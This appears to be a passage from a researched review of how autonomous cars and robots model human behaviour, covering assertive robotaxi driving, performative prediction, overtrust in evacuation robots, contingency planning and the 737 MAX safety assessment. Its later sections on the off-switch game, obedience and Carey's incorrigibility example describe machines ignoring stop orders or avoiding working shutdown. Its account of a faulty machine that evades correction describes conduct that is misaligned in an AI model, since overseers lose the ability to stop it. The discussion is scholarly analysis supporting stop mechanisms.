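Much of the evidence from streets is anecdotal, and it conflicts. Changing Lanes asserts that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that a driverless car will not insist on its right of way, but the one encounter it describes in detail is imagined. Tech Brew (2023) reports the opposite from five rides in San Francisco, where pedestrians and drivers gave the Waymo car plenty of room and seemed nervous about what it would do. The nervous reactions came first, so people may have grown bolder with experience, but many other explanations would fit the two accounts equally well.

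IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a study in which a remotely operated robot patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it moved off in the opposite direction. Children deliberately blocked it, mostly in groups with no adult nearby, and some went on to kick and punch it.

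The researchers gave the robot a model of human behaviour that estimated the chance of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the place was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the chance was high, the robot headed for a crowd or a taller person. This reduced abuse in the mall, but the rule is crude. It treats a group of short adults as a threat and a tall teenager as protection, and a robot that avoids children cannot help them. The study also did not test a robot that refused to give way, so it shows that children obstruct a robot that gives way, but not whether they do so because it gives way.

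Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, warn that people might step in front of driverless cars just to interrupt them, mentioning attacks on robots in malls. Their survey of older research on pedestrians suggests how such behaviour could spread. People are more likely to break the rules of the road after seeing someone else break them, and they accept shorter gaps in traffic when they cross in a group. A city's pedestrians could therefore change their behaviour much faster than the 99 encounters in the earlier example imply, because each person also learns from watching others.

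There appears to be no study that follows the same pedestrians for months or years as driverless cars become common in their city, so nobody knows how much of Millard-Ball's prediction is coming true.

### More assertive cars

Companies can respond by making their cars yield less readily. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, long known for extreme caution, had begun to change lanes briskly and pull away fast. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for operating at scale in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo also says that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable to others, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors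 on San Francisco Streets*. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but neither article quotes Waymo as blaming pedestrians.

Several complaints concern crosswalks. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler replied that a prediction should not override a law designed to protect him. A year later, a man told Bindley that a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he was past its front. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident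 database, *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), reports a near miss with a toddler in a crosswalk.

These reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how often it does. Bindley also cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure covers the company's whole record, so it cannot show whether the more assertive driving style has made the cars safer or more dangerous.

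Assertive driving can discourage people from stepping out, but it leaves less room to stop when someone does. Suppose a person steps out 8 metres in front of a car that brakes at 7 m/s² with no delay. If the car has already slowed to 30 km/h, it stops in 5 metres. If it has stayed at 40 km/h to signal that it won't yield, it hits the person at about 12 km/h.

The threat is also partly a bluff. If the car always brakes when someone is in its way, a pedestrian who knows this can still force it to stop. To make the threat real, the car would sometimes have to keep going. If the penalties in the simple game apply to both sides, each must push ahead 1% of the time to give the other a reason to yield, and both will do so in one encounter out of 10,000. For a large fleet, that would mean crashes every day. If a crash is as bad as a million waits, each side needs to push ahead only one time in a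 million, but a company would still be programming its cars to risk hitting someone to save time. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people could replace the threat of a crash. That is safer only if the car predicts the person's next step well enough to avoid hitting them.

Another option is to reduce what people gain from pushing in. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which participants took the right of way from a self-driving car in a simplified driving task. When the car adapted its driving to penalise this, repeat offences fell significantly. But a taxi in a city may never meet the same pedestrian again, so a penalty would have to work through the reputation of the whole fleet. Changing Lanes proposes social pressure instead, with a loud alarm or an operator's voice drawing attention to people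 who block a car.

### When a prediction makes itself true

The dispute over crosswalks shows how a model of human behaviour can produce the behaviour it predicts. If a car's software predicts that a person at the kerb will wait, the car keeps going and the person has to wait. The recording then shows that the prediction was correct. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that the prediction alters what it predicts.

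Suppose that when an approaching car slows down, 60% of the people at a crosswalk cross in front of it, and when it does not, only 1% step out. The car slows whenever its model gives a chance above 5%. Two forecasts are then correct:

| Forecast | What the car does | People who step out, per 1,000 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Slows down | 600 | 0.24 |
| 1% | Drives on | 10 | 0.01 |

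Each forecast leads to the behaviour it predicts. If the developers retrain the model on recordings from cars that drive on, it will keep predicting 1%, however much data they collect. A policy is *stable* if retraining on the behaviour it causes does not change it.

A stable policy can still be a bad one. Suppose slowing down delays the car by 5 seconds each time, and having to let the car pass delays a person by 10 seconds. Over 1,000 encounters, slowing down causes 5,000 seconds of delay. Driving on causes 5,900 seconds, because 590 of the 600 people who wanted to cross have to wait, and the other ten step out in front of a car that is not slowing. Slowing down is safer and causes less delay, yet its forecasts have 24 times the error, because people's behaviour is harder to predict when they have a choice. A developer who chose the model with the lower error would therefore choose the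 worse policy.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be a human model together with the driving that follows from it, and let $D(\theta)$ be how people behave once they are used to that driving. Then

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \text{error}\big(\theta,\, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{good}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \text{harm}\big(\theta,\, D(\theta)\big).$$

A policy is stable if no other model would predict people's behaviour with less error while they keep behaving as they do under that policy. Finding a good policy means comparing the harm each option would cause, given how people would behave under it. Repeated recalibration, such as the method Binny and Dixit tested on simulated vehicles, searches for a stable policy.

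Too much caution can also be stable. If pedestrians learn that the car always slows, the share who cross in front of it may rise from 60% to 95%. The model will then correctly predict 95%, and the car will keep slowing for everyone. However much data the developers record under one policy, they can't learn from it whether another would be better. They would have to try another policy at comparable crosswalks, wait for people to get used to it, and compare injuries and delays for everyone on the street. They would also have to decide how much a pedestrian's time is worth compared with a passenger's.

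### Following a robot that has already failed

People who expect a machine to protect them may also stop protecting themselves. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch reviewed 31 virtual reality experiments, and in five of them the driverless car slowed down in every trial. One research team warned that this could teach participants to step onto the road without checking. That would be dangerous on a real street, where even a car that brakes at once may not have room to stop.

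In the best-known experiment on misplaced trust in robots, a robot guided each participant to a meeting room before a mock fire (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes what happened. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While each participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

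All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Because that half was only 13 people, as many as about 20% of similar people could still refuse to follow after seeing a failure, but the researchers had expected most to refuse.

But following the robot was not obviously a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and there was smoke in the corridor. Smaller follow-up tests are better evidence of overtrust. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had entered. The only way the researchers found to make people doubt the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible reasons for following the robot: the participants, who were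 mostly students, may have been polite, thought that the experiment required it, or guessed that they were not in danger.

An online experiment by the same group gave a very different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from a virtual maze twice, each time with or without a robot guide. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had performed poorly in the first round, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot again. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people rely more on a robot. The tasks also differed. The robot in the maze had failed at the job it was offering to do again, whereas the robot in the building had been clumsy on the way to a meeting room, which people may not have taken as a sign that it did not know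 the exits.

Later studies confirm that people often, but not always, follow a robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a less familiar exit. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions another group's mock evacuation in which only about 12% followed a robot. Other people may influence evacuees more than the robot. In the simulations described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit.

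An evacuation robot therefore needs an accurate model of how people will respond to its advice. If designers expect people to check the robot's directions but 95% obey without checking, one outdated map can send nearly everyone to a blocked exit. If designers expect obedience but only 12% follow, the robot is mostly an obstacle. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for robots to keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of leading them.

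### Do drivers take more risks with assistance?

*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because something offers protection. A driver with automatic braking might follow the car ahead more closely or look at a phone more often. If the system prevents a share $e$ of crashes and drivers get into dangerous situations more often by a share $r$, the number of crashes changes by a factor of

$$(1 - e)(1 + r).$$

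A system that prevents 60% of crashes still halves the number of crashes if dangerous situations become 25% more common, since 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. Dangerous situations would have to become two and a half times as common to cancel the benefit.

The best evidence against full compensation is the crash record. In the PARTS data, cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. That figure already includes any crashes that drivers caused by relying on the system, so any compensation left most of the benefit intact. The evidence is weaker for pedestrians, where PARTS found a reduction of only 8.5% in injury crashes. If a system would prevent 20% of these crashes with no change in driving, a 14% increase in dangerous situations would cut the reduction to roughly the same 8.5%. There is no evidence in the data that this happened, but it can't be ruled out, because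 the data cover crashes and not how people drove beforehand.

Evidence that people relax when a machine is in charge comes mainly from automated driving, such as the Tempe crash, in which the operator was distracted. That is only one crash, and her job was to supervise a car that drove itself. Looking away is much more tempting in such a car than in one that only brakes itself in emergencies. Measuring compensation directly would require recordings of the same drivers before and after they got the system, continuing until they had time to learn what it does.

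## When should the machine wait, warn or defer to a person?

A machine that has low confidence in its forecast of what a person will do has options besides immediately trusting the forecast or stopping. It can do something that suits several forecasts and decide later, act in a way that makes the person's intention clearer, warn the person, or let a person decide. All of these options take time and depend on how people respond.

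### Keeping both options open

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian who is walking up to the kerb 25 metres ahead. In one second, the pedestrian will have either stopped or stepped out. The car can brake at up to 7 m/s² with no delay and regains speed at 2 m/s². It could spend that second in three ways:

| During the second, the car | If the pedestrian steps out | Time lost if the pedestrian waits |
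|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Hits them at 22 km/h | None |
| Brakes gently, at 2 m/s² | Stops 2 metres short | 0.14 seconds |
| Brakes hard, at 7 m/s² | Stops 11 metres short | 1.1 seconds |

After a second of gentle braking, the car is travelling at 11.9 m/s with 12.1 metres left, and it needs $11.9^2/(2 \times 7)$, or about 10.1 metres, to stop. If one in 200 such pedestrians steps out, the risk is 0.5%. That is below the 1% intervention threshold in the earlier examples, so a car that could only brake hard or do nothing would drive on. Braking gently for all 200 adds about 29 seconds of delay in total and prevents the one collision.

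Gentle braking also gives the car longer to decide. At a steady speed, it must start braking hard within 0.8 seconds to be sure of stopping, but if it is already braking gently, it has 1.2 seconds. In the bookshop simulation by Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot needed at least 0.9 seconds to detect that its model did not fit a person's behaviour, so a few tenths of a second can matter.

Engineers call this *contingency planning*. The machine prepares a separate plan for each thing the person might do, but all the plans begin with the same action. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast it with reactive methods, which follow one plan until the machine detects a problem and then switch to a fallback. They find engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly plan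 ahead for uncertainty about other road users.

Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, apply contingency planning to a car driving past pedestrians who may cross. The car looks for the set of plans with the lowest average cost:

$$\min \sum_m p(m)\,\text{cost}_m(u_m)$$

Here $m$ is one possible future, such as "the nearest pedestrian crosses", $p(m)$ is its probability, and $u_m$ is the car's plan for that future. Each plan must be safe in its own future, and all the plans must be identical for the first second.

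The probabilities affect only which safe plan the software chooses, because the safety requirement applies to every listed future, however unlikely. If the software puts the chance of someone crossing at 0.1% when it is really 5%, the car will brake later and harder than it should, but it will still be able to stop. Contingency planning is therefore much less sensitive to wrong probabilities than planning that ignores any future below a probability threshold. It does not protect against a future missing from the list, such as one in which a pedestrian walks on along the pavement and then turns back into the road.

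In simulations of 30 minutes' driving, the researchers compared this planner with one that prepared to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was unclear, and with an ideal planner that knew in advance who would cross. The table shows average speeds in metres per second:

| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Prepares for the worst | Contingency planning | Knows who will cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
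| 20 | 5% | 7.8 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 25% | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 25% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With 20 pedestrians per kilometre and 5% of them crossing, contingency planning recovered about 60% of the speed that the worst-case planner lost. The gain was smaller when more people crossed, because the car often had to stop anyway.

The planner assumes that everyone's intention will be clear after one second. If it is not, the car, which replans ten times a second, may put off braking until it has to brake hard. The planner also ignores how people respond to the car. Phiquepal and Toussaint give the example of a pedestrian who becomes more inclined to cross after seeing the car slow down.

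*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) warns that a car that commits to one plan too early may choose the wrong one. Its method calculates the latest moment at which the car could still follow either plan by accelerating or braking as hard as possible. But waiting until then leaves no margin for error. In the example above, if the car waits the full 1.2 seconds and its brakes respond a tenth of a second late, it will stop about a metre too far forward.

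Zheng and colleagues suggest that software might treat another driver's intention as settled once its estimated probability passes a level such as 95%. Safety then depends on the model's probabilities again. In the earlier example of the missing bus stop, the model came to assign a 97% probability to a goal that the person was never heading for.

### Acting to find out

A machine can also choose an action to learn from the person's response. Suppose a car's software gives a 50% chance that a pedestrian standing at the kerb wants to cross. If the car keeps its speed, 20% of people who want to cross will step forward in the next second, and so will 5% of those who don't. Most people in both groups stand still, so if the pedestrian stands still, the chance that they want to cross falls only to 46%. If the car slows early, 80% of people who want to cross might step forward, and 10% of those who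 don't. The chance that the pedestrian wants to cross would then fall to 18% if they stand still and rise to 89% if they step forward.

A car can also test what people will do by edging forward, for example at a junction to see whether another driver will give way. But this uses up the space the car would need if the guess were wrong, while slowing early adds to that space. Slowing early is therefore usually the better test around pedestrians. Its main drawback is that some people will cross only because the car slowed.

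The planner that Phiquepal and Toussaint tested cannot choose an action in order to learn what people intend, because it assumes that their intentions will become clear whatever the car does. In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick argue that passively watching people often reveals too little about them, which forces a robot to be overcautious. They propose that the robot signal danger and watch how the person responds.

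### Warning someone who may not have noticed

In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' model, each pedestrian chooses the movement with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of reaching the goal} + a \times \text{danger from the car}$$

The number $a$ is 1 if the person takes the danger into account and 0 if not. The car estimates it from the person's movements. Suppose the car starts with even odds that $a$ is 1, and a person who takes the danger into account has a 30% chance of walking on towards the car's path at each step, compared with 90% for one who doesn't. If the person walks on for one step, the probability that $a$ is 1 falls to 25%, and after two it is 10%. The car gives a warning when its limit on the risk of collision, 10% in the simulations, starts to restrict its plan.

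Of 1,000 simulated pedestrians crossing in front of a car, half took the danger into account from the start, a quarter did so only after a warning, and a quarter never did. With warnings, the car slowed about 90% less often and came to a full stop about 70% less often than without them.

These figures probably overstate the benefit on a real street. The quarter of simulated pedestrians who had not noticed the car were all programmed to heed the warning. Real people may not hear a warning, may not realise it is for them, or may freeze. The simulated pedestrians also moved by the same rule that the car used to predict them, so the test did not cover cases where the car's model of people was wrong.

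Another problem is that $a = 0$ covers both people who have not noticed the car and people who have noticed it but walk on anyway, perhaps because they think avoiding a collision is the car's job. A warning may help the first group but gives the second no new information. The car could use the warning to distinguish between them, since someone who walks on after a clear signal has probably chosen to. But that person might be deaf or wearing headphones, so the car still has to be ready to stop.

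In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) tested the estimate of $a$ on a small wheeled robot moving towards a walking person. The robot correctly distinguished a person who made room from one who did not, and deviated 62% more from its shortest path for the one who did not. The demonstration was small and included no warnings, so it shows that the estimate can work outside a simulation but not that people heed warnings.

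A late warning may do little good. A car at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. A pedestrian who takes 1 second to react has 0.8 seconds left, enough to walk 1.1 metres. The machine also has to predict which way they will go. In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians who noticed the danger in the first half of the crossing ran back, and those who noticed it later ran forward. A car that swerves behind someone as it sounds its horn could hit them if they turn back. It is safer to warn early, while the car is slowing, than to warn instead of braking. But earlier warnings also produce more false alarms, and people learn to ignore warnings that are often false.

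### The off-switch game

Instead of warning a person, a machine can let them overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when this is worthwhile for a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action with value $U$ to the person, and it has three options:

1. Act at once, for an average value of $E[U]$.
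2. Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The person then allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose a robot's action has a 75% chance of being worth +8 and a 25% chance of being worth −12. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows the true value will allow the action when it is worth +8 and stop it when it is worth −12, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 on average. Waiting is better by 3, which is the average harm that the person prevents.

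In general, if the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the gain from waiting compared with the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

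The gain shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. For a noisily rational person, the chance of allowing the action is $\pi(U) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta U})$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes, as in the earlier sections. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way round.) In the example, the gain is:

| $\beta$ | Allows the good action | Allows the harmful action | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
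| 1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 23% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 35% | −0.5 |

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the robot would do better to act without asking. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

The robot's uncertainty also matters. If it is certain that the action is worth +3, letting someone overrule it cannot improve the result and will make it worse if they err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who first communicates their preferences and may reason imperfectly. It proves that a robot will leave the off switch working for such a person only if it is uncertain about what they want. An overconfident model of the person can therefore remove the robot's reason to defer when their correction would be most useful.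 But a robot that is much less certain than it should be will keep asking when it could be helping.

### When the model behind the obedience is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders, each of which it can obey or ignore. They prove that if the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to do better, because a robot that always obeys carries out the person's poor orders too. They give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

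A misspecified model can reverse this result. Suppose a nurse tells a delivery robot to take the long way round a ward at night because the short way passes sleeping patients. The robot's model includes only time and battery use, and treats less of each as better. Neither factor can justify the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and goes past the patients.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few when engineers are unsure what people care about, although longer lists make Bobu and colleagues' check for a missing objective less sensitive.

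Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of what it calculates. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. With the learning method they recommend, a robot with a suitable model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot often would not have obeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did little harm when they were not.

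Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a machine with a wrong model may stop deferring altogether. In one example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so the loss of 50 looks like a gain of 54. The faulty machine ignores an order to stop, because it calculates that carrying on is better whatever the person prefers. Even with the best possible orders, the average result over all the machines is about −1.

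If the order to stop instead bypasses the machine's calculations, the person can order the safe action and then stop any machine that disobeys, which gives an average of +0.9. But a faulty machine may still avoid situations in which the stop order works. Carey therefore argues for a small stop module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, works even when the rest of the software is wrong, and gives the machine no incentive to disable it. An emergency stop button that cuts power to a robot's motors is a simple version.

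Carey also shows how the test with the first orders can fail. If the software records two different actions, such as slowing and stopping, as the same one, it may appear to predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the test. It could then keep slowing down when the person has ordered it to stop.

Carey's objection is compatible with the proofs about deference, because the proofs assume that the machine's model is correct apart from the uncertainty it already accounts for. The objection matters more for a machine that protects people, since models of human behaviour are so often wrong in ways the machine cannot detect. A separate way to stop the machine is worth having even if it usually has good reason to defer.

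### Does deference suit protection?

In the off-switch game, the person knows the value of the action better than the robot does, but someone in danger may know less. Suppose a warehouse robot can block a worker from stepping into a forklift's path, and there is a 10% chance that a forklift is coming. Compared with letting the worker go, blocking is worth 100 if a forklift is coming and −1 if not. Blocking without asking is therefore worth 9.1 on average. If the robot asks first and the worker always knows whether a forklift is coming, the average is 10. But if the worker fails to notice one forklift in five and tells the robot to move, the average falls to 8. Asking is worse than blocking once the worker misses more than 9% of forklifts, even if asking takes no time.

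Deference is much more valuable when the intervention itself does serious harm. If the harm from needless blocking were 20 instead of 1, for example because the robot had to hold the worker back rather than briefly get in the way, blocking without asking would be worth 10 − 18 = −8. Asking a worker who misses one forklift in five would still be worth 8.

The person may also have seen the danger and accepted it. A paramedic might run across a busy road to reach someone who is injured. If a robot at the kerb mistakes this for inattention and blocks the way, it overrules a choice that the paramedic was better able to make. A car should still brake for the paramedic, because braking leaves them free to cross, and they can accept the risk of being hit without wanting the car to drive on.

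To decide whether to defer, the machine needs to estimate what the person knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that learns people's goals will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person doesn't order an unnecessary shutdown. On a street, a person's gaze is some evidence of what they have observed, but they can look towards a car without noticing it. Silence is even weaker evidence. A silent person may agree with the machine, may not have noticed the danger, or may trust the machine too much, like the people who followed a robot that had already gone wrong.

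### Handing over control

Giving control to a driver or supervisor also relies on a model of human behaviour, because the designers have to predict whether that person will be watching, understand the problem and act in time. Suppose an operator prevents 95% of crashes when watching the road and none when looking away. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and an operator who did the same would prevent about 63% of crashes (0.66 × 95%). A machine designed for an operator who always watches the road would hand over control even when it had an 80% chance of avoiding the crash itself, making the crash more likely.

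The two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner show what can happen when designers rely on such an assumption. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, which triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

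MCAS was conventional automation that applied a fixed rule to sensor readings and did not predict what the pilots would do. The model of pilot behaviour was in Boeing's safety assessment, which NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, counter it immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because of these assumptions.

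Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded to the nose-down movement, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause that movement. The pilots in the tests therefore did not get the other warnings that such a fault produces. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed. The pilots on that flight switched off the electric trim, which moves the tail surface that MCAS controlled. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. They flew on using manual trim and landed safely. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric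 trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It published this before the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations were complete, so the finding concerns the safety assessment and does not fully explain the crashes. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight landed safely, but even they did not respond immediately in the way the assessment required, so their landing does not show that Boeing's assumption was right. A safety assessment has to cover the range of responses that trained pilots may give.

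The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to reduce the harm that results when pilots do not respond as assumed. It also called for better methods of testing such assumptions before an aircraft enters service. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular system.
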